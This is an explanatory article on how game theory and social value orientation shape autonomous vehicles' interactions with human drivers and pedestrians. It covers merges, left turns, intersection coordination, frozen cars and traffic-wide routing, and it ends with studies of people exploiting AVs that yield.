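| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| AV goes | −10, −10 | 3, −1 |
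| AV yields | −1, 3 | −2, −2 |

If both cars go, they collide. If both yield, each loses a little more than if the other had gone, because they have wasted time and still have to settle who goes first.

Like the merge described earlier, this game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which one side goes and the other yields. The payoffs don't favour either outcome.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. If the driver goes with probability p, the AV is indifferent when

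−10 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = −1 × p − 2 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 5/14, or 0.36. The AV's probability is the same, because the game is symmetrical. Two egoists would therefore both go 13% of the time and both yield 41% of the time.

Changing both players' social value orientation (SVO) angles affects whose payoffs they count. Prosocial players add the two payoffs together and altruists count only the other player's payoff, so the same calculation gives different probabilities.

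| Both players are | Each goes | Both go | Exactly one goes | Both yield | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic (0°) | 36% | 13% | 46% | 41% | −1.64 |
| Prosocial (45°) | 21% | 5% | 34% | 62% | −1.36 |
| Altruistic (90°) | 7% | 0.5% | 13% | 86% | −1.64 |

Concern for others makes collisions rarer but stand-offs more common. Two altruists end up exactly as badly off as two egoists, because the extra stand-offs cancel out the benefit of fewer collisions. Either of the two stable outcomes would give the pair an average payoff of +1. Both outcomes exist at all three angles, so concern for others doesn't determine which car goes first.

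The table is useful for showing what can go wrong when nothing distinguishes the two cars, but its probabilities aren't realistic predictions of how people drive. If an egoist met a prosocial driver, the mixed equilibrium would have the egoist go 21% of the time and the prosocial driver 36%, because each driver's probability has to make the other indifferent between going and yielding. In real traffic, the egoist would probably go more often.

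### What breaks the tie

In this game, an egoist should yield if the other car is more than 36% likely to go, and go if it is less likely than that. The threshold is 21% for a prosocial driver and 7% for an altruist. Even a weak cue can therefore settle who goes first, if both sides interpret it the same way.

A priority rule is the strongest cue to who goes first. At a give-way line, both drivers expect the car on the main road to go first, so it does. The rule works even if it is unfair, as long as both drivers know it. The cars that Sisask and colleagues trained in self-play avoided collisions at give-way lines without learning this rule, so a human driver would often have expected the opposite of what they did.

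Arrival order also decides who goes first at a four-way stop, whatever the drivers' values. It fails if two cars arrive so close together that each driver could believe they were first. Where a lane ends, drivers may have neither cue, or may disagree about which one applies.

A small early movement can decide a merge before either car reaches the gap, because it helps the other driver predict whether the self-driving car will go or yield. In an invented example, a driver starts by giving the self-driving car a 36% chance of going. Such cars speed up slightly 80% of the time when they are about to go and 20% of the time when they are about to yield. If the driver sees the car speed up, the estimate rises to 69%, and even a driver who cares only about their own interests should yield. If the driver doesn't see it speed up, the estimate falls to 12%, and the driver should go.

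*Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models lane changes as communication between drivers. The simulated drivers reveal what they want through small changes in speed or path, and also move in ways that test what the other driver wants. On NGSIM, a set of recordings of California highway traffic, the model's prediction error for mandatory lane changes was up to 20% lower than that of a version without communication. Its estimates of communication also correlated with questionnaire scores from people in a driving simulator.

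In the fitted model, finding out what the other driver wanted mattered more than asserting one's own wishes. The model doesn't require drivers to signal on purpose, since any change in speed can reveal a preference.

A car's motion is a poor cue to who will go first if both cars speed up together, if the cue comes too late for the other driver to respond, or if other drivers have learned that the AV often speeds up and then yields. Slowing down early can settle the order just as well as speeding up.

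### Taking the lead or moving together

A leader-follower planner breaks the tie by assigning roles in advance. If the AV is the leader, it goes, the driver yields, and the AV gets a payoff of 3. But if the driver hasn't accepted the follower role, both go. With these payoffs, the AV should go only if the driver is more than 64% likely to yield.

A simultaneous planner looks for a Nash equilibrium without making either car the leader. Schwarting and colleagues chose this approach partly because it removes the leader's indirect control over the follower. But the planner still has to pick one of the equilibria, and its choice can depend on details of the calculation.

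Some planners work out each car's best response in turn until nothing changes. If the calculation starts with both cars yielding, the first one to update switches to going, and the other keeps yielding. If it starts with both cars going, the first one to update switches to yielding. A designer could therefore unintentionally give one side priority by choosing a starting point and an order of updates.

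*Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,879 encounters in six datasets of recorded driving to find out which form fits real traffic better. The researchers compared each car's speed with its probable speed on an undisturbed route, and counted its behaviour as changed once the two differed by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 0.4 seconds. They called an encounter concurrent if both cars changed their behaviour within 0.4 seconds of each other, and sequential otherwise.

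| Encounters | Concurrent | Sequential | Only one car changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges in INTERACTION, an international dataset | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| Crossing conflicts in INTERACTION | 44% | 49% | 7% |
| Merges on German highways (highD) | 44% | 48% | 8% |
| Conflicts at German roundabouts (rounD) | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| Merges in nuPlan, a dataset for testing planners | 58% | 34% | 9% |

Both patterns are common everywhere, so no single form of game fits all traffic. In sequential encounters, once one car had changed first, the order of changes stayed stable 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and type of encounter. That supports leader-follower models for some encounters, but a planner would still have to work out which kind it was in.

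The car that changes its behavior first doesn't necessarily go first, because its driver may have braked to let the other in. Changing first also doesn't always cause the other car to react. Li and colleagues looked at cases in which the second car either made a new change after the first or had changed beforehand, and only 41% were new changes. This figure leaves out cars that never responded, so an AV can't use it to predict how often moving first will work.

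About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, faster than most drivers can react to something unexpected. Many of those drivers had probably anticipated the move or were slowing for some other reason. The researchers caution that how drivers decide, and whether they reach an equilibrium, can't be determined from timing alone.

### Three merging planners in simulation

*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* compares simultaneous and leader-follower planners directly, along with a planner of its own. The new planner borrows from evolutionary biology, where strategies that do better become more common. If p is the AV's probability of yielding, it changes at the rate

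p × (1 − p) × (payoff from yielding − payoff from merging)

The other driver's probability changes in the same way, and the planner looks for an outcome where both would stop changing. In the two-car game, whichever car starts with the higher probability of going ends up going. If the AV starts with a 50% chance of going and the other driver with 30%, the AV's chance rises to 100% and the driver's falls to zero. Early motion decides the order on the road in much the same way.

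The planner calculates payoffs from travel time, comfort and safety, and adjusts them as it observes the other driver. In one simulation, the AV sped up after about 2 seconds to test how the car behind the gap would respond. Half a second later that car sped up too, so the AV merged in front of a more cautious driver further back. When all five cars on the main road were aggressive, the AV kept slowing down until it could merge.

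In the main comparison, each planner faced five simulated drivers with a mix of following distances in 100 tests. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so lower jerk means a smoother ride for the drivers on the main road. A longer time to collision means a larger safety margin.

| Planner | Collisions | Average jerk | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0% | 0.31 m/s³ | 4.51 s |
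| Leader-follower | 1% | 0.31 m/s³ | 5.85 s |
| Another game-theoretic planner | 6% | 0.42 m/s³ | 5.45 s |
| Evolutionary | 0% | 0.25 m/s³ | 6.22 s |

The leader-follower planner left more time than the simultaneous one, but a single collision is too little evidence to say which is safer. The planners came from different research groups and differed in more than the form of their game, so the comparison can't show which form is better. The evolutionary planner did best overall, but in a scenario its designers had built, with drivers who followed a simple formula.

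*RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) trained a neural network to merge by trial and error in simulation instead of solving a game. The reward combined the AV's outcome and other drivers' outcomes according to an SVO angle. The AV's part rewarded speed, but not going faster than the car ahead. The other drivers' part rewarded the AV for choosing a large gap, entering it near the middle and going at least as fast as the car behind.

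The self-driving car started on a ramp at 13 metres per second and joined traffic that had entered the road at 26 metres per second. Three quarters of the simulated drivers in the nearest lane were cooperative. Poots tested each setting in 100 merges and counted a conflict whenever any vehicle braked hard.

| AV's SVO angle | Collisions | Conflicts | Average speed when merging | Merges far from the middle of the gap |
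|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1% | 9% | 21.4 m/s | 19% |
| 45° | 0% | 2% | 24.1 m/s | 6% |
| 90° | 0% | 7% | 24.7 m/s | 36% |

The egoistic AV merged the slowest, often in front of faster cars. The altruistic AV matched the speed of the traffic behind it but sometimes came up too fast on the car ahead, and in four of its seven conflicts the AV itself had to brake hard. The prosocial AV mostly avoided both problems. But with 100 merges per setting, the difference between two conflicts and seven could easily be due to chance.

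The prosocial AV also had no collisions in the heaviest traffic that Poots tested, although conflicts rose to 5%. Even in that traffic, the nearest lane carried only about one car every 3.6 seconds, or one every 92 metres at full speed. Much of the task was choosing an existing gap, so the results are less informative about traffic so dense that somebody has to make one.

Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, tested harder lane changes. Their planner, Bayesian iterative best response, starts with up to 128 possible paths for the AV and five predicted paths for each nearby car. It scores each path for collisions, progress and comfort, given the current weights on everyone else's paths, and then adjusts its weight:

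new weight = old weight × exp(confidence × score)

The planner updates the AV first, then each of the other cars, and repeats this ten times. Its confidence in a driver depends on whether the game or the original prediction has better matched that driver's recent motion. If the game has been wrong, the planner makes smaller adjustments and stays closer to the original prediction, which usually makes it more cautious.

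The main test used 30 lane-change scenes in light, medium and heavy traffic, with simulated drivers controlled by a model trained to react as people do. The game-based planner scored 70.0 out of 100, compared with 63.4 for a planner that chose from the same kind of candidate paths but assumed other cars would hold their speed. On routine scenes the game-based planner did slightly worse, scoring 87.4 against 88.5 on one benchmark and 86.5 against 89.5 on another.

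The benefit also depended on how the simulated drivers behaved. When they followed a simple car-following formula instead, a version of the planner adapted to that setting scored 84.5 on the lane changes, compared with 84.1 for the simpler planner. A planner that tries to influence other drivers can't gain much if those drivers hardly react as people would.

Distelzweig and colleagues replaced their predictor, which forecasts each car separately, with one that forecasts all the cars together. The score on a broader set of difficult scenes fell from 55.6 to 49.4. They attribute the drop to the joint forecast, which already assumes one way for the cars to resolve the encounter. If it predicts that the AV will wait, the planner has little opportunity to evaluate going first.

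### Merging with real people

The tests of all these merging planners used simulated drivers. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) instead put 20 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. The participants worked in pairs and drove either on a highway or on a ramp joining it, sometimes meeting each other and sometimes an AV. The researchers told them they would always be driving with the other participant.

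The AV used a well-known controller by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues. The controller in effect plans as a leader, because it predicts how a human will respond to each of its possible manoeuvres and picks the best one. The simulator held both cars at set speeds until they reached the merging lane, so every encounter began under controlled conditions.

| Participant's position | Other car | Collisions in 200 trials |
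|---|---|---|
| Highway | Human | 2 |
| Highway | AV | 5 |
| Ramp | Human | 1 |
| Ramp | AV | 6 |

The difference in collisions wasn't statistically significant. In most trials the car already on the highway stayed in front, but participants on the ramp merged ahead of the AV less often than they merged ahead of another person. Participants also looked longer at the AV, whichever lane they were in, and were less likely to report feeling safe at the end of the merge.

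Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. Several described the AVs as aggressive or hard to read, and one complained that a car seemed to waver between accelerating and stopping. Five of the 13 said they responded by taking the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven said they became more cautious. The same unclear driving therefore made some people go and others wait, which is a problem in a game where both sides need to expect the same outcome.

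This is stronger evidence about human reactions than any of the simulations, but it concerns only one controller. Scarì and colleagues had to change the controller's model of the car's motion and retune its weights for the simulator. One participant reported AVs skidding, so some of the discomfort may have come from poor vehicle control rather than how the AV negotiated. Most participants were students or researchers at a technical university, with an average age of about 26.

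Most earlier tests with people were more limited. In Sadigh and colleagues' original study, eight participants watched the road from above. In one of the most thorough studies, Li and colleagues asked 24 people how safe and comfortable they felt when they met a self-driving car at a simulated intersection, but each person met it only three times.

### Left turns and intersections

An AV turning left across oncoming traffic usually has to give way, so the law already determines which of the two stable outcomes applies. In heavy traffic, however, the AV might never get to turn. An oncoming driver can slow down to offer the other outcome, in which the AV goes first, but the AV then has to recognise the offer.

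In the two-car game, an oncoming driver who yields to the turning AV lowers their own payoff from 3 to −1 and raises the AV's from −1 to 3. The driver should therefore yield only if their social value orientation (SVO) angle is above 45°. This threshold is lower if a long wait has made turning worth more to the AV.

Schwarting and colleagues simulated a left turn in which an altruistic driver slowed down, which fits this pattern. But this was a single example with simulated drivers, and it doesn't show how often an AV would wrongly assume that a slowing driver is offering to let it go first.

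An intersection can also have a central coordinator that assigns the order. In 2019, Buckman, Pierson and colleagues, in *Intersection Coordination of Mixed Autonomous and Human Vehicles with Heterogeneous Social Preferences*, simulated a coordinator that starts with first come, first served. It then considers swapping each pair of neighbours in the queue, and does so only if both are better off by their own SVO-weighted waiting times:

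utility = −cos(φ) × own wait − sin(φ) × other's wait

Suppose one car is due to wait 4 seconds and the next one 9 seconds. If they swapped places, the first would wait 6 seconds and the second 5. The first would lose 2 seconds and the second would gain 4, so the first agrees if its angle is above about 27°, while an egoist would refuse. A swap can save this much time if, for instance, the first car's path crosses that of the car already in the intersection and the second car's doesn't.

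| Rule and drivers | Average wait |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5.25 s |
| Swaps, all egoistic | 4.94 s |
| Swaps, mixed orientations | 4.43 s |
| Swaps, all prosocial | 4.07 s |

Here concern for others shortens waits without causing stand-offs, because the coordinator decides which car goes first. The cars only have to accept its decision, and they go in order of arrival unless they agree to swap.

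The benefits weren't evenly shared. Human drivers in the simulation couldn't tell the coordinator which way they were going, so it had to reserve the whole intersection for each of them, while an AV needed only its own path. Swaps therefore tended to move AVs ahead of human drivers, some of whom waited longer than under first come, first served. Buckman and colleagues made everyone in the simulation prosocial, so the coordinator could assume that human drivers were willing to wait. Real drivers might not be, and most intersections have no coordinator to enforce the order.

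At a junction with neither lights nor a coordinator, a planner can try to learn who goes first from human driving. Tong, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, trained one on 215 recorded encounters at a T-junction in the United States. They rewarded it for matching the human drivers' SVO angle at each moment and the time they took, and penalised it for collisions. They then tested it on 17 other encounters.

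| What guided the planner | Correct order in training cases | Correct order in test cases |
|---|---|---|
| SVO angle | 82% | 94% |
| Speed | 65% | 76% |
| Imitation of recorded drivers | 72% | 65% |

The 94% represents 16 correct out of only 17 test cases, so the 82% on the much larger training set is probably closer to the planner's accuracy elsewhere. In some cases the imitation planner produced the stand-off from the two-car game, with both cars stopped before the point where their paths crossed.

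Despite its name, the angle in this study doesn't measure concern for others. Tong and colleagues define each driver's outcome as speed divided by distance to the conflict point, which is one over the time needed to get there. The angle is then

φ = arctan (own arrival time / other driver's arrival time)

The angle is about 27° for a car that is 2 seconds away when the other is 4 seconds away, and 45° if both would arrive together. In effect, the reward reflects which car is on course to arrive first, so it isn't surprising that the planner learned the order better than one guided by speed alone.

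The network also controlled both cars in every encounter, so it could make one yield and the other go. That is much easier than getting a human driver to agree.

### Pedestrians and the frozen car

In the two-car game, each side makes only one decision, but a car and a pedestrian approaching a crossing can both keep adjusting. Charles Fox, Fanta Camara and colleagues modelled this as sequential chicken, named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. At every step, each side chooses whether to slow down, and if neither does, they get closer to a collision.

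A simple version uses the earlier payoffs and gives the car and the pedestrian three chances to slow down. If exactly one slows, the other goes first. If both slow at the same step, they end in a stand-off. If neither has slowed after the third chance, they collide. Solving the last step first gives the value of reaching it. That value then replaces the −10 for neither slowing in the step before, and so on back to the start.

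| Both sides are | Keeps going at 1st, 2nd and 3rd chance | Collision | One goes first | Stand-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 98%, 89%, 36% | 9.6% | 58% | 32% |
| Prosocial | 69%, 56%, 21% | 0.7% | 71% | 28% |
| Altruistic | 20%, 18%, 7% | almost 0% | 33% | 67% |

Egoists leave the decision until the last moment, so more time barely reduces their collisions. Prosocial players often slow earlier, while there is still time for the other player to go. They have far fewer collisions than egoists and slightly fewer stand-offs, although they had many more stand-offs than egoists when each side had only one decision. Altruists still spend most encounters waiting for each other.

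The example assumes that both sides have the same amount to lose, which is unrealistic when one of them is on foot. It also assumes that neither knows in advance what the other will do. If pedestrians know that a car will always stop, they can go first.

Camara and colleagues have tested a game-theoretic controller with people, who encountered a simulated AV in virtual reality. Scarì and colleagues list the study as one of the few exceptions among pedestrian experiments, most of which use AVs with pre-recorded movements. Experiments with pre-recorded movements can show how people react to an AV, but not how the two negotiate, because the AV can't respond to what the person does.

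The freezing robot problem described earlier differs from the problem of two altruists at a crossing, because a car that rates every motion as too risky may stay put even when the pedestrian is waiting for it to go. The two-car game shows how this can happen. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 instead of 10, the AV should go only if the other side is more than 99.5% likely to yield. Suppose that, because people are hard to predict, the AV's estimate of that likelihood never exceeds 98%. The AV then waits at every step, however long the pedestrian stands still.

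Designers could make the penalty for waiting grow over time. With these numbers, the AV would go at 98% once the penalty had grown by 15 units. But the crossing would be no safer, and the AV would be accepting a 2% risk that it had rejected a moment earlier. If the real risk is far below 2%, a better prediction model would get the AV moving without raising the risk it accepts.

Crosato, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*, also blame frozen cars on planners that overestimate the risk of a collision. They added an SVO term to the reward of an AV that learned by trial and error in simulation. By changing that term, they could vary its behaviour towards a pedestrian from fairly reckless to extremely prudent.

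Adjusting the weight on the pedestrian's safety gives designers useful control over how the car drives, but it doesn't correct an exaggerated estimate of risk. If the estimate is too high, a planner that gives the pedestrian's safety more weight is even more likely to freeze. Reducing that weight would get the car moving again, but the car would also drive more aggressively in encounters where the danger is real.

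## How much concern for others is best for traffic as a whole?

An AV that slows down to let a car in also delays everyone behind it, but refusing may leave the other car stuck or cause a crash that delays far more people. The SVO angle that suits a single encounter may therefore not be best for the whole road.

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained AVs at many SVO angles to find the best one. They simulated a highway with four AVs and 20 human-driven cars, plus a car trying to join from a ramp. The AVs learned by trial and error, with an SVO-weighted reward that included a large bonus if the merge succeeded. Cars couldn't stop on the ramp, so a car that failed to merge hit the barrier at the end.

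Crashes and failed merges were least common at an angle between fully egoistic and fully altruistic. A fully altruistic AV gets no reward for its own progress or for driving smoothly, which may be why it did worse. At the best angle, the AVs took on different roles. In one example, an AV slowed and then changed lanes to open a gap, while the other AVs sped up. Both the AVs and the human drivers travelled further on average than when the AVs were egoistic.

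A human driver's attempts to merge failed 12.2% of the time when all four AVs were prosocial, compared with 74.4% when only one was. But Toghi and colleagues designed the scenario so that no AV could open a gap for the merging driver alone, so this doesn't show that a single prosocial AV is useless in ordinary traffic. The best angle depends on the size of the merge bonus and on how the reward adds up other people's outcomes, so a designer with a different reward couldn't simply copy it.

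In similar simulations, Valiente and colleagues varied how aggressive the human drivers were, from those who kept a 3-second gap to those who kept a half-second gap. Prosocial AVs made the most difference among aggressive drivers. AVs trained only among conservative drivers did worst when the researchers moved them into aggressive traffic, probably because they had learned to rely on human drivers to make room. Training among moderate or mixed drivers prepared AVs better for other kinds of traffic.

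### Why selfish choices can slow everyone down

Even when nobody crashes or gets stuck, drivers who each minimise their own travel time can increase the total for all drivers. Suppose 100 cars reach a bottleneck at about the same time. Going straight through takes one second for each car on that route, and a detour always takes 80 seconds. If everyone minimises their own time, 80 cars go through and 20 take the detour. Every trip then takes 80 seconds, so nobody can gain by switching, and the total is 8,000 seconds.

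The marginal social cost of a choice is the time that one more car adds for everyone, including itself. On a road with x cars, it is

marginal social cost = own travel time + x × (delay that one more car causes each of the others)

With 80 cars going through, the marginal social cost of going through is 80 + 80 × 1 = 160 seconds, which is the car's own travel time plus a one-second delay for each of the 80 cars. Taking the detour adds only 80 seconds. The total travel time is lowest when 40 cars go through, because the marginal social cost is then 80 seconds on either route. The total falls from 8,000 to 6,400 seconds, a saving of 20%.

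Now suppose that some of the cars are AVs that minimise the total, while human drivers still minimise their own time.

| AVs among the 100 cars | Human drivers' time | AV passengers' average time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 s | – | 8,000 s |
| 20 | 80 s | 80 s | 8,000 s |
| 40 | 60 s | 80 s | 6,800 s |
| 60 | 40 s | 80 s | 6,400 s |
| 80 | 40 s | 70 s | 6,400 s |

The first 20 AVs don't improve traffic, because whenever one takes the detour, a human driver who would have taken it goes through the bottleneck instead. Once no human drivers are left on the detour, each additional AV helps, until there are 60. At that point the AVs' passengers are no worse off than at the start, but the human drivers get all of the benefit.

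### Altruistic AVs at a ramp

*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* finds a similar threshold at a weaving ramp, where cars joining a highway cross the paths of cars about to leave it. Drivers in the outer lane who are staying on the highway can remain in that lane or move to the inner one. The analysis covers ramps where too many of them move over because they ignore the delay this causes others. The AVs help by staying in the outer lane.

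In the main example, AVs made no difference to the total delay until they were about 60% of these drivers, and the delay was lowest at about 70%. Below 60%, each AV that stayed in the outer lane made that lane slightly less attractive, so a human driver moved over instead. Between 60% and 70%, all the AVs were in the slower lane and all the human drivers were in the faster one. With a mix of several types of AV and human driver, the total delay didn't start to fall until about 75%.

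These percentages are shares of the continuing traffic in one lane, so they don't translate directly into shares of all vehicles. The study also fitted its cost formulas to simulated traffic light enough to avoid queues, so the formulas may not hold on an already jammed ramp, where drivers would most want the help.

The study's best results came from fully altruistic AVs, which seems to contradict Toghi and colleagues. The explanation is mostly in the formula:

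cost = cos(φ) × own delay + sin(φ) × marginal social cost

Because marginal social cost already includes the AV's own delay, an AV at 90° gives its own delay the same weight as anyone else's, equivalent to 45° in the usual formula. At 45°, it gives its own delay twice the weight of anyone else's, equivalent to about 27° in the usual formula. AVs with in-between angles such as 45° reduced total delay, but not to the minimum.

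The two studies are compatible. Toghi and colleagues found that AVs shouldn't ignore their own outcomes, and the fully altruistic AVs at the ramp take theirs into account. Equal weights are also the natural choice for minimising total delay.

### When concern for others backfires

AVs can weigh everyone's time equally and still make traffic worse. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) analyses traffic in which AVs choose routes by marginal social cost while human drivers take the fastest route for themselves. It shows when the AVs improve traffic, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

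The AVs never increase the total travel time if every route passes through the same junctions in the same order, so that drivers choose only between parallel roads from one junction to the next. They change nothing if all routes would take equally long on empty roads, because AVs and human drivers then rank the routes the same way. On other networks, even a few AVs can increase the total travel time.

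In one of Yi and Wei's examples, every trip takes 13.89 units of time when all the drivers are human. A direct road takes 18.30, so nobody uses it. A self-driving car that switches to that road adds 4.41 to its own trip. It switches because, by its marginal-cost calculation, this saves other people at least 4.89. But human drivers then change their routes to use the space it left, and the real saving is only 4.38, which is less than the time the car loses.

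In this example, total travel time rises until self-driving cars make up about 5% of traffic. The increase is only about 0.1%, so it is more a reason for caution about the method than a forecast of worse traffic.

The AVs wrongly treat the human drivers' routes as fixed. At the weaving ramp, a central controller acts as the leader in a Stackelberg game and anticipates how human drivers will respond. It can't make the total worse, because it can always make the AVs drive as human drivers would. Yi and Wei also find that putting all the AVs under one controller doesn't change the outcome if that controller still treats the human drivers' routes as fixed. Predicting how people will react may therefore matter as much as the weight given to their outcomes.

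### Can self-interested AVs do just as well?

The main challenge to prosocial weights comes from Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*. They trained AVs on a simulated three-lane ring road one kilometre long. The reward was simple:

reward = weight × own speed − penalty for changing lanes

The AVs learned when to change lanes, but a standard formula controlled their speed. Chen and colleagues compared them with AVs that followed the simulator's usual lane-changing rules.

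| Share of AVs | Increase in maximum flow per lane |
|---|---|
| 25% | 90 vehicles per hour |
| 50% | 130 vehicles per hour |
| 75% | 98 vehicles per hour |

A busy highway lane carries roughly 2,000 vehicles an hour, so these gains are around 5%. The AVs gradually gathered in the same lanes and followed one another closely, which left more room for everyone. Chen and colleagues fitted a simpler model to the simulated speeds and estimated that human drivers got about 65% of the benefit.

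This is good evidence that AVs can sometimes improve traffic without giving any weight to other people's outcomes. But the result depends heavily on how closely the AVs could follow. In the simulation, AVs had to stay at least 1 second behind another AV and 1.25 seconds behind a human driver, while human drivers stayed at least 1.5 seconds behind anyone. Grouping together therefore saved space, and it also helped the AVs go faster. All the AVs in the study shared one neural network, so it is unclear whether AVs from competing companies would group together in the same way.

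It is also not clear that everyone gained, because Chen and colleagues counted a result as good for both groups even if one group's average speed fell slightly. To count all 12 combinations of traffic density and AV share as successes, they had to allow speeds up to 4% lower than in the comparison runs. For human drivers alone, a 1% allowance was enough.

The reward wasn't purely selfish either, because the lane-changing penalty was included partly to account for the effect of lane changes on surrounding traffic. The trained AVs changed lanes less often, while the human drivers changed lanes more.

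Self-interest worked here because the choice that made an AV faster also freed up space for others. That isn't true at the 100-car bottleneck, where egoistic AVs would choose exactly as human drivers do and the total would stay at 8,000 seconds, or at a merge where somebody has to brake. AVs need some concern for others, or an incentive with the same effect, when helping traffic makes their own passengers worse off.

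Road space can also go to waste when both sides concede too much. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of a language model, one representing all AVs and the other all human drivers, bargain over how much of the road each group would get. The copies agreed in 32% of trials when both were told to be aggressive, and in 99% when both were told to be fair. But the fair bargainers sometimes left part of the road unclaimed, so only 73% of their trials met the study's standard for full use of the road space.

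The result is similar to two altruistic drivers each waiting for the other. It can suggest ideas to test in traffic, but it can't show how much time real drivers would lose, because the study didn't simulate any driving and human drivers don't negotiate as a single group.

### Smoothing traffic on real roads

The best physical evidence comes from a more modest kind of help, absorbing waves of braking. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the braking spreads backwards through the cars behind. A car can absorb this wave by letting a gap open ahead of it and holding a steady speed.

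*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2018), by Raphael Stern and colleagues, describes an experiment in Arizona with a little over 20 cars on a single-lane ring about 260 metres around. The human drivers produced stop-and-go waves without any obstacle or lane change. When one car began controlling its speed automatically, the waves largely disappeared. In the best run, the variation in speeds fell by about 80%, fuel use fell by about 40%, and traffic flow rose by about 14%.

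In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tried the idea in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, using 100 cars with modified cruise control. People still steered the cars, and overhead cameras recorded the surrounding traffic. In the 2025 article *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing*, Nathan Lichtlé and colleagues reported a trend towards energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. They also found less variation in speed and acceleration.

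The Nashville result is less certain than the ring result. Traffic on an open highway changes from day to day, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the controlled cars. Lichtlé and colleagues also caution that precise measurements are difficult to get from so much video, and they estimated energy use with a model. Still, the experiment took place among ordinary commuters on a real highway, and the estimated savings extended to cars that the researchers didn't control.

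Wave smoothing comes close to calibrated prosociality because researchers can measure its effects on other drivers directly. When Lichtlé and colleagues trained their controller in simulation, they penalised it for fuel used by the human-driven cars behind it as well as its own. Without the penalty for their fuel, it might have learned to save its own by making them use more. Researchers can check whether the cars behind use less fuel, brake less often and keep a steadier speed. They don't have to infer what any driver cares about, as they would to estimate an SVO angle.

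Smooth driving also seems to work with far fewer AVs than are needed at the weaving ramp. About one car in 20 was enough on the ring, partly because the human drivers couldn't undo the effect. They had only one lane, so they had to follow the smoother car, whereas drivers at the ramp could respond to each helpful AV by changing lanes.

The ring also doesn't show how much time the AV's own passengers could lose. Nobody could overtake the automated car or cut in front of it, so its passengers shared in the faster traffic. On a highway with several lanes, other drivers can move into the gap ahead of the AV. If traffic is moving at 10 metres per second and the AV restores a 2-second gap behind each 5-metre car that cuts in, it loses about 2.5 seconds each time. Ten cut-ins would delay its passengers by 25 seconds. That is a small loss if dozens of drivers behind get a smoother trip, but the passengers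 may notice only the cars pulling in front of them.

### What the simulations leave out

The simulated human drivers in these studies follow fixed rules or simple formulas. They may take a gap or a faster lane when one appears, but they don't learn over several weeks to rely on AVs giving way. If real drivers do learn this, AVs will lose more time than the simulations predict, and the best weight on other people's outcomes may be lower.

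The simulations also treat the number of AVs as fixed, although passengers can choose how to travel. With 60 AVs at the 100-car bottleneck, AV passengers take 80 seconds while human drivers take 40. A company that sent one of its cars straight through would save that car's passengers 39 seconds and delay 40 other cars by a second each. With only 20 AVs, it would gain nothing by doing this, so companies have the strongest reason to stop cooperating when the AVs are helping traffic most.

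A toll could remove that temptation. Yi and Wei note that if every driver paid for the delay they caused, selfish choices would produce the lowest total travel time. At the bottleneck, the right toll would be worth 40 seconds of a driver's time, and 40 cars would go through even if everyone was egoistic. But human drivers would have to pay it too. A rule that applied only to AVs could stop robotaxi companies from undercutting one another, but their passengers would still have a slower trip than if they drove themselves.

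## Do people take advantage of cars that yield?

In the two-car game, even an altruist should go if the AV is sure to yield, because otherwise both cars wait. Going first is therefore not exploitation in itself. The worry is that drivers will cut in front of an AV or go out of turn when they would have let a human driver go first, because they know the AV will brake. If enough drivers did this, a company whose cars yield readily would give its passengers slower trips and could lose them to a competitor whose cars yield less.

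### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) uses game theory to analyse encounters between pedestrians and AVs. In his summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he argues that pedestrians usually wait for cars today, even where they have right of way, because they have far more to lose than the driver, who might be drunk or distracted. An AV is never drunk or distracted, so people can step out in front of it as long as it has room to brake.

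Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 unit by crossing immediately and loses 10,000 by getting hit. If one human driver in 1,000 fails to stop, stepping out has an expected loss of 10, so the pedestrian waits. If one AV in 100,000 fails to stop, the expected loss is 0.1, so the pedestrian goes. These numbers are invented, but they show how making a car safer can also make its trips slower, because more pedestrians step out in front of it.

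Millard-Ball expects this to slow AVs in dense city centres and shift some trips to walking and cycling. He also suggests that one AV could cut in on another, since the other would reliably brake.

His result depends on people being able to recognise an AV, as The Drive points out. If they can't, they face the average risk across all cars, and in the example stepping out would be worthwhile only once AVs made up more than 91% of traffic. Kalantari also found that real drivers and pedestrians don't follow a Nash equilibrium, so the model is better evidence of an incentive than of what people will do.

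### Machine partners in money games

For *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine online experiments in which people played games for small sums with either another person or an AI agent. In the Trust game, the first player could end the game, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player could then give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents.

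People expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human. Among second players, 79% expected a human partner to trust them, and 83% expected an AI partner to. But when their partner did trust them, 75% shared with a human and only 34% with an AI.

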